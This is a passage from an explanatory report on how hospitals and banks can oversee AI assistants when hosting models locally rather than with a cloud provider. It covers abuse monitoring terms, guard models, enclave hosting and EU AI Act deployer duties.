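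Review also takes a lot of time, as the example in the first section showed. A cloud provider reviews a small part of its customers' flagged traffic at its own expense and for its own purposes. A local operator has to staff all of the review itself, and hospitals don't usually have psychiatrists or compliance officers with time to spare.

The better argument for outside monitoring is its independence. A bank's managers may not want to discover that their assistant has been helping traders evade a rule, and staff who report to those managers may not press the issue. A provider has less reason to ignore the problem, unless the bank is one of its biggest customers. A local operator could get some of this independence by having an auditor or a second department check a sample of messages, including ones the guard passed.

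The better argument for local oversight is that the people doing it know the work. Most harms specific to a hospital or bank depend on who is asking, which records they may see and what they are trying to do. An outside provider lacks most of that context, and general guards perform unevenly on professional rules, as the tests on medical, financial and legal content showed. Local hosting probably gives an organisation better oversight of its own rules if it assigns reviewers and tests its guard. An organisation that does neither has less oversight than an ordinary customer of a hosted service. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations adopting open-weight AI are not addressing its risks.

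### Hosted contracts with less monitoring

The same hospital might not have the provider's full monitoring even if it used a hosted service. Microsoft recognises that some customers with highly confidential data don't want its staff to read their text, or have no right to allow it. Eligible customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which stops Microsoft from storing prompts and answers, or having people review them, to detect abuse. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate, but doesn't say by how much.

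Modified monitoring is separate from the real-time filter that blocked Müller's notes. Microsoft lets every customer adjust the filter's severity thresholds but requires registration for further changes to the filter or to abuse monitoring. Only managed customers can apply for modified monitoring, and Bell's start-up could not get that status. A large hospital group may therefore be able to keep Microsoft's staff from reading its text, while a small clinic has to accept human review or host its own AI.

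The terms also vary between products. Microsoft may store customers' data from preview versions of its generative AI services to monitor for abuse, and its employees may read flagged text, unless the product's terms rule this out. According to the answer on Microsoft Learn about Claude, Foundry's documentation doesn't clearly state how long Anthropic keeps prompts and answers. An organisation that negotiates modified monitoring for one model can't assume the same terms cover a new feature or another company's model.

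A hosted customer with modified monitoring still has automated detection and filter updates, and can still be suspended, but no outside person reads its suspicious messages any longer. It loses much less oversight by moving to local hosting than a customer on a standard contract would, so the standard contract is the wrong comparison for many hospitals.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform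 the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents they identify, so a deployer that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
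| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the rules take effect | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use will be covered only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. The law firm Cooley says the EU postponed the first date mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

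Many in-house assistants will probably not count as high-risk. Bonn's hospital limited its system to text assistance and ruled out autonomous clinical decisions, and its compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer. If a hospital turned an open-weight model into a diagnostic tool under its own name, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and face heavier duties. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a hospital can be a provider even if it never sells the tool.

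The AI Act has a special rule for banks. If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules. It keeps the AI logs with the records that financial law already requires. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of monitoring then depends on financial rules that were mostly not written with guard models in mind.

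The six-month minimum for logs could conflict with Bonn's 30-day limit on keeping chats if the hospital used its system for a high-risk purpose. Article 26 allows exceptions under data protection law, and the required logs need not include the full text of every chat. The hospital could keep each guard verdict, its time and the policy version for six months and delete the text after 30 days. But a reviewer investigating an incident in the third month would then see that the guard had flagged something but be unable to read it. Keeping the text of confirmed incidents for longer would solve most of this problem.

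Neither Article 26 nor the special rule for banks requires a guard or sets a minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate for one, and no other law appears to do so. The closest thing to a quality standard is in a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The law sets no limit on how many attempts the safeguards may miss, and deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

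For now, good evidence of oversight is mostly organisational. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says a company should be able to name the reviewer, what they can decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next, and should keep a record of what happened. An organisation could do all of this with a guard model that misses half of the harmful messages, and it would find out only by running its own tests.

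### Between hosted and local

The Bank of Korea runs a commercial model on local hardware. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Provides Generative AI Platform to Bank of Korea* describes how Naver's NeuroCloud product places the company's cloud infrastructure and its HyperCLOVA X model in the customer's data centre, so the bank doesn't have to send its documents to Naver. Digital Today reports that the network is completely separated from outside ones, so Naver presumably can't watch for abuse remotely. Naver could still supply new versions of the model and its filters if the contract covers this and someone physically brings them to the bank.

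The same approach could bring a frontier model into a hospital, but the hospital would then be responsible for monitoring a more capable system. The provider might insist on safeguards, such as a built-in filter that the customer can't turn off. That would bring back Müller's problem, and the hospital couldn't change the filter.

Another approach keeps the model on the provider's servers but runs it in a hardware-isolated enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so the provider's administrators can't read it. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running, then encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. The customer has to trust the chip maker and the checked program, but not the provider's staff.

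An enclave rules out ordinary human review by the provider, but a guard can still monitor messages from inside it. The guard can send its verdicts to the customer, or send the provider a count of flags without the text. The provider can also see which account is calling and how often, and can suspend it. However, nobody at the provider can check whether a high count reflects abuse or ordinary use in a psychiatric ward, so the customer's own staff would have to read the flagged messages.

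Grünig and colleagues suggest renting virtual machines from a secure European cloud company as a less technical option. The hospital would choose the model and the guard, as it would on its own hardware, and they think renting might cost less. Singapore puts its own guard in front of commercial models, which costs even less in hardware but sends text to outside companies.

| Arrangement | Can the provider's staff read flagged text? | Who can detect patterns of misuse? | Can the provider cut off access? |
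|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hosted contract | Yes | Provider and customer | Yes |
| Hosted, modified monitoring | No human review for abuse | Provider (less accurately) and customer | Yes |
| Hosted in an enclave | No | Customer, and provider if the guard reports counts | Yes |
| Provider's model on the customer's site, disconnected | No | Customer | Not remotely |
| Open-weight model on the customer's site | No | Customer | No |

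The first two rows describe Microsoft's terms, and the others follow from how each arrangement works, so an individual contract may differ. In every arrangement, the customer can detect patterns if it keeps logs and runs a guard model. An organisation that isn't ready to do this should probably choose one of the hosted arrangements.

### Whether local systems miss more

Nobody appears to have compared harm or missed incidents in local and hosted systems used for the same work. The Bonn pilot tested network isolation and asked users about errors, and the Magdeburg survey asked about satisfaction. Microsoft doesn't publish how many incidents its monitoring catches in sectors such as health or banking. Even if local operators and hosted providers both published their counts, a higher number could mean either more misuse or better detection.

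An organisation that uses both kinds of system could compare them. Its staff could write 500 harmful test messages based on its own rules, send half through each system over several weeks, and record how many reached a human reviewer and how long that took. If each system caught about 80%, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The test would need the provider's agreement, because 250 harmful messages from one account could easily look like abuse and get the customer suspended.
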